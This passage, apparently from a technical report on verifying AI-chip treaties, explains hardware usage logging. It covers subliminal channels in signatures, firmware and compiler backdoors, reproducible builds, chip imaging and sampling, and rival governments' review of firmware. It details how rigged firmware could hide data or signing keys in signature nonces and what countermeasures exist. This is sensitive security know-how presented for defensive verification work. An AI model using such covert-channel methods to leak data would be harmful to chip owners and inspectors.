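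Engineers at an American nuclear weapons laboratory worked on much the same problem during the Cold War.

### Simmons and the treaty sensors

In the late 1970s, when negotiators were discussing further limits on underground nuclear tests, Sandia National Laboratories built an unattended seismic station that could help detect tests from inside the country being inspected. That country might alter the station's data to hide a test. Encrypting the data would prevent this, but the inspected country would then not know what the station was sending out.

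*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution called "authentication without secrecy". The station encrypts each message with a secret key. The inspected country gets a different key, which lets it read each message before passing it on but not forge one. A digital signature on a readable log entry has the same effect.

Gustavus Simmons, who worked at Sandia, then found a flaw in this approach. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos they were in. In ScienceBlogs' retelling (*revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, 2018), a sealed unit in each silo would detect whether it held a missile, and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets would authenticate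 the answer. Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in the authentication, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

In the simplest version, two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same text. The module sends one to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The inspected country decrypts whichever message it receives, sees the text it expected, and passes the encrypted message on.

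The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly thought this would be easy to prevent in practice. The system cost too much, so the United States never used it. Some of the background is uncertain, and one reader of the blog suspects the plan concerned a different missile, the MX.

### How a signature can carry a secret

Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, which leaves room for hidden data. Simmons gives the example of the ElGamal scheme, an ancestor of the ECDSA signatures that many security chips use today. The scheme has a public prime number p and a public base w. The chip has a secret key u and publishes k = wᵘ mod p. To sign a log entry m, it picks a random number r, computes

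x = wʳ mod p,

and finds the number y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by confirming that wᵐ = kˣxʸ (mod p), without knowing u or r.

Suppose the firmware replaces r with a secret message. The signature still passes the check, but someone who knows u can solve the second equation for r and read the message. To everyone else, the signature looks like any other, provided the firmware first encrypts the message so that it looks random.

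If the firmware's designer can predict r, they can also solve the equation for u, the signing key, using a single signature. They could then forge that chip's log, so the inspector has as much reason as the owner to worry about where r comes from.

An ECDSA signature of the usual size can hide about 256 bits, or 32 bytes, of data. If each of the 10,000 chips signed one entry a day for 30 days, the signatures could carry 9.6 megabytes. This is far too little to smuggle out a large AI model, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. But one signature could carry the key to an encrypted copy of the model that a spy had obtained elsewhere.

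A designer without either number can still hide a few bits by trial and error. The firmware signs the entry repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until a secret test on the signature gives the bits to be sent. Eight bits take 256 attempts on average, and 20 bits take about a million. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) proves that an attack that treats the signing algorithm as a black box can't avoid this kind of limit. It also proves that an attacker can undetectably subvert any cryptographic algorithm whose output is random enough, but not a deterministic one.

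### Closing the hidden channel

The obvious remedy is a signature scheme that allows exactly one valid signature per message. Some forms of RSA have this property, provided the chip's key is well formed. A fixed rule for computing r from the entry isn't enough, because the owner would need the secret key to check that the firmware followed it. Unique signatures also conflict with the advice to add a post-quantum signature to each entry, since the main post-quantum standard allows many valid signatures for the same message.

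The owner can instead help choose the random number. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) describes such a protocol for the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. The device and the browser produce each signature together, so the device can't choose the random number by itself. The browser learns none of the device's secrets, and the result is an ordinary ECDSA signature. Signing in took the device 57 milliseconds instead of 23, a delay that wouldn't matter for a daily log entry.

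In a metering scheme, the owner's server would do what the browser does in Dauterman and colleagues' design. As in that design, the chip and the server would generate the key jointly, so a manufacturer couldn't load a key it already knew, and the owner would learn only the public half. This would remove one of the inspector's worries about copied secrets, though a rigged chip might still leak its key by other means.

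A third option removes any hidden data from the chip's output without changing the chip. *Subversion-resilient signature schemes* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) describes a "reverse firewall", which uses only public information to replace each signature with another valid one for the same message. This works only with signature schemes that allow such replacement, and the owner would be the natural party to run the firewall.

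Even if its signatures hide no data, a logger could send a few bits by delaying its entries, a method that Dauterman and colleagues exclude from their analysis. The owner could prevent this by collecting the entries and forwarding them all at a fixed hour. A logger could also hide bits in the last digits of the total, which is another reason to round it.

The nonce that the inspector sends to the chip looks random, so it could hide a command that a backdoor recognises, such as an instruction to stop working. To prevent this, the owner's server could hash the nonce with a random number of its own and give the chip only the result. The inspector could later use the server's number to recompute the hash and confirm that the log entry was new, but couldn't have chosen what the chip received.

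The owner is best protected if the logger can read only the counters, over wires that only carry readings out. Such a logger has little to leak, because it can't access the model, and it can't interfere with the accelerator. Logging in the GSP gives the owner much less reassurance, because the GSP's firmware manages the whole GPU.

### From source code to binary

Both governments would still have to confirm that the logger in the chip is the one they agreed on. Each step from the design to the running device needs a different check.

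| Link | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open review and mathematical proof | A wrong specification |
| Compiler | Builds with independent compilers | A flaw that the compilers share |
| Binary | Reproducible builds and a public release log | A bug in the approved source code |
| Signing key | Signatures from both governments | Nothing, if both keys stay secret, but approval may be slow |
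| Running firmware | Attestation with a fresh nonce | An exploit after start-up |
| Boot ROM | Comparison of published code with images of the chip | Flaws that reviewers overlooked, which nobody can patch |
| Silicon | Imaging of randomly chosen chips | Small changes, and a backdoor in the design itself |

If the firmware's code is open source, each government's experts can look for flaws, but they may not recognise a deliberate one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that the parties justify each design choice to each other, so that a choice made without a good reason is easier to notice.

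Formal verification goes further by proving that code always meets a written specification. DICE* showed that this is practical for a small security program. Since about 2018, Nvidia has written some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs. SPARK's tools can prove that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it, which would rule out the buffer overflows that broke several older security processors. With a more detailed specification, they can also prove that the program does the right calculation.

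The inspector would want a proof that each total in the log equals the sum of all 1,188 registers, and the owner would want a proof that nothing else affects the outgoing message. But if the specification listed only 1,125 registers, the proof would succeed even though the total could be about 5% too low. An inspector also couldn't rely on Nvidia's proofs without seeing the firmware, which is closed-source.

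A compiler turns source code into the binary that the processor runs, and can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could even reinsert the backdoor whenever it was used to compile a clean new version of itself.

Reproducible builds deal with part of this problem. The developers remove everything that makes two builds differ, such as dates and file locations, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. American and Chinese engineers could each build the logging firmware on their own computers and compare their hashes with the hash of the released version. If all the hashes matched, they would know that nobody had replaced the released binary with a different one. But the hashes would also match if both teams and the developers had used the same corrupted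 compiler, which would put the same backdoor in every build.

They could test the compiler by compiling its source code with an unrelated compiler, then using the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match it. Alternatively, they could prove that the firmware binary behaves as its source code specifies, as researchers have done for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a building block.

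A public release log would prevent the manufacturer from secretly making a special firmware version for one customer. Anyone can read the log, and removing or changing an entry would be detectable. Its hashes form a tree, so about 20 of them are enough to prove that a given release is in a log of a million. If the log's operator showed Washington and Beijing different lists, the two governments could find out by comparing the single hash at the top of the tree.

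Each government should also write its own checking software, because a verification program supplied by the other side could accept a forged entry. In *Public-Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, Bellare, Riepel and Shea (2025) study attacks on hash functions and signature checks, which may seem safe to borrow because they contain no secrets.

### Shared approval and urgent patches

Aarne and Petrie propose that every firmware update for guarantee processors would need signatures from all of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the factory would put into each device. A voting system would be quicker but less attractive to major powers. If an update needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to be sure of blocking an update aimed at its own chips.

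In their proposal, each update also expires, at first after about a month, and later perhaps after three. A device without a new update then locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules. This keeps everyone up to date but also creates the kill switch that owners fear. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly free its own chips from the rules, then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign updates.

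One proposal would let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of an old firmware version. If one signature is enough, a state could secretly extend a flawed version for use in its own data centres. If a majority has to sign, two of three approvers could withhold an extension from the third until it meets their demands. With only two approvers, a majority means both, so either could veto an extension.

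A usage log can avoid the worst of this because it doesn't have to control the chip. When firmware expires, the accelerator can keep running and the inspector can stop accepting its log entries. The 14-day update deadline suggested earlier should start only when both governments have signed the update. Otherwise the inspector's government could refuse to sign and then penalise the owner for being late.

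Urgent patches are still a problem. If reviewers take 30 days to approve a patch and owners then have 14 days to install it, chips can remain vulnerable for 44 days, longer than the hypothetical training run. A government exploiting the flaw could also prolong the review. The two sides could sign a reduced version of the firmware in advance, leaving out the optional functions where flaws are most likely. A counter fixed in hardware would help even more.

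### Imaging the silicon

Someone has to physically examine the chip to check its boot ROM and circuits, because a compromised chip could still report the right hash.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well microscope images reveal differences between a chip and its design file. They used four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. One team created ten differences for each chip, at random positions. In four places, the chip had a logic cell (a small group of transistors) where the file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip had a different cell from the file. A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the file.

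| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells without switching the chips on. The three misses were all on the chip with the smallest transistors, and the H100's transistors are much smaller still. Ruhr University Bochum's *detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that a clean room, machine learning and microscopes designed for chips could improve the results.

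The areas examined were also tiny. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover the 814 square millimetres of an H100. A dedicated logging processor of one square millimetre would take less than two days, which is another argument for a small, separate logger. The inspector would also have to examine the counters in all 132 compute blocks and the wires leading from them. Puschner and colleagues looked only at the cells, so their results don't show how well anyone could spot a rerouted wire.

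They also assumed that any tampering happened at the factory, not in the design file. If the file itself contained a backdoor, the chip would match the file and the comparison would find nothing wrong. The governments would therefore have to show that the file matches the readable hardware code their experts had reviewed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned layout against this code as an open research problem.

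### How many chips to destroy

Imaging destroys the chip, so the inspector can examine only a sample. If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspector picks 300 at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

provided the inspection always recognises an alteration. If it recognises only half of them, the probability falls to

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%,

and the inspector would need about 600 chips to get back to 95%. A useful backdoor would probably involve many cells, however, and the inspector has to notice only one of them.

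A sample of 300 chips is 3% of the hypothetical cluster. Imaging one square millimetre of each chip would take ten microscopes about a month and a half. If false alarms were as common as in the 28-nanometre test, people would have to check more than 100,000 suspicious cells. Dust caused many of the false alarms in that test, and it rarely lands in the same place twice, so comparing chips should remove a large share of the false alarms.

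Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices, with detailed imaging of some or all of those. If a manufacturer made 1,000 altered devices, the tested sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Applied to the hypothetical cluster alone, the same rate would mean testing ten chips. If 1% of the cluster's chips were altered, the chance of finding one would be less than 10%. The suggested rate therefore makes sense for a factory's entire output, but not for one data centre.

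Sampling also helps the inspector more than the owner. A dishonest owner would have to alter hundreds of chips to hide a significant amount of work, so a random sample would probably include one. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to leak a powerful model. If one of 10,000 chips had a backdoor, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. The owner therefore has to rely more on limiting what any logger can read and send.

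The chips must be chosen at random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them alone. Aarne and Petrie would also have a party other than the manufacturer test the chips. They would assign finished devices to customers at random, station observers from each bloc in the factory, and give independent researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

A 2025 dispute showed how little either side can prove today. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to hand over documents and explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with American export rules. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited a claim, which it attributed to American experts,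 that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Thubron doubted this would convince the Chinese authorities (*Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*). The regulator's published statement included no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia's denial came with no way for outsiders to check the closed firmware.

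China may have reasons besides security to be wary. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that by November 2026 the United States was allowing sales of the more powerful H200 on certain conditions, but Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy it as its own chip industry gained momentum. Chinese military suppliers seem less worried. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found procurement notices in which military-linked institutions explicitly asked for Nvidia chips or equivalents, though the records don't show what suppliers delivered. Better proof of what the firmware does would answer the security objection, but Beijing might still prefer chips from Huawei.

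American inspectors may soon have the same problem with Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Washington is tightening its controls while China, led by Huawei, builds its own AI chips. A treaty would have to cover those chips too, and American experts would ask Huawei for its source code.

Britain has tried something similar. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff could examine the code of its telecoms equipment, supervised by British intelligence. The code stayed in the building, which protected Huawei's trade secrets. But in 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't reliably show that the code they had reviewed was the code running in British networks. Reproducible builds would have solved that part of the problem.

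A similar review room might satisfy Nvidia, but a foreign government would want to rebuild the binary on its own computers. The easiest compromise would be to publish the small logger in full and keep the rest of the chip's firmware secret. This works only if the secret firmware can't change the counters or the log, so the reviewers would also need to see the hardware that prevents it from doing so.

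### Designing it together, or twice

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rival governments to reach a design they both accept. The governments could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or each build their own version of the critical parts. Existing code and chip designs are relatively easy to check, but existing tamper-resistant enclosures are not, so Aarne and Petrie expect joint development to matter most for the enclosures.

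Joint work has a modest precedent. In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese institutes held technical exchanges on arms control and the protection of nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated monitoring equipment together in Beijing. The exchanges ended soon afterwards, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapons designs. Engineers from the two countries could evidently work together on sensors and seals, but the equipment was for China to protect its own material, so neither side had to rely on it to catch the other cheating.

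If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own processor. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes a similar solution for treaty sensors, linking two or more authentication systems so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge the data undetected unless all the parties collude, and no party has to keep any of the data secret from the others. The paper assumes that the sensor's own readings can be trusted.

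An American and a Chinese processor could read the same fixed counter and each sign the total. The inspector would accept an entry only if both signatures were valid and the totals matched. In Aarne and Petrie's more general version, the device locks down when the two processors disagree. Either government could then disable the other's chips by having its own processor give a wrong answer. With a usage log, the inspector would only need to mark the entry as disputed and examine that chip.

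Aarne and Petrie expect such duplication to raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Two small loggers should add far less. But both would depend on the same counter, made by one factory, so the inspector would still have to test that counter with calculations of known size and examine some of the chips under a microscope.
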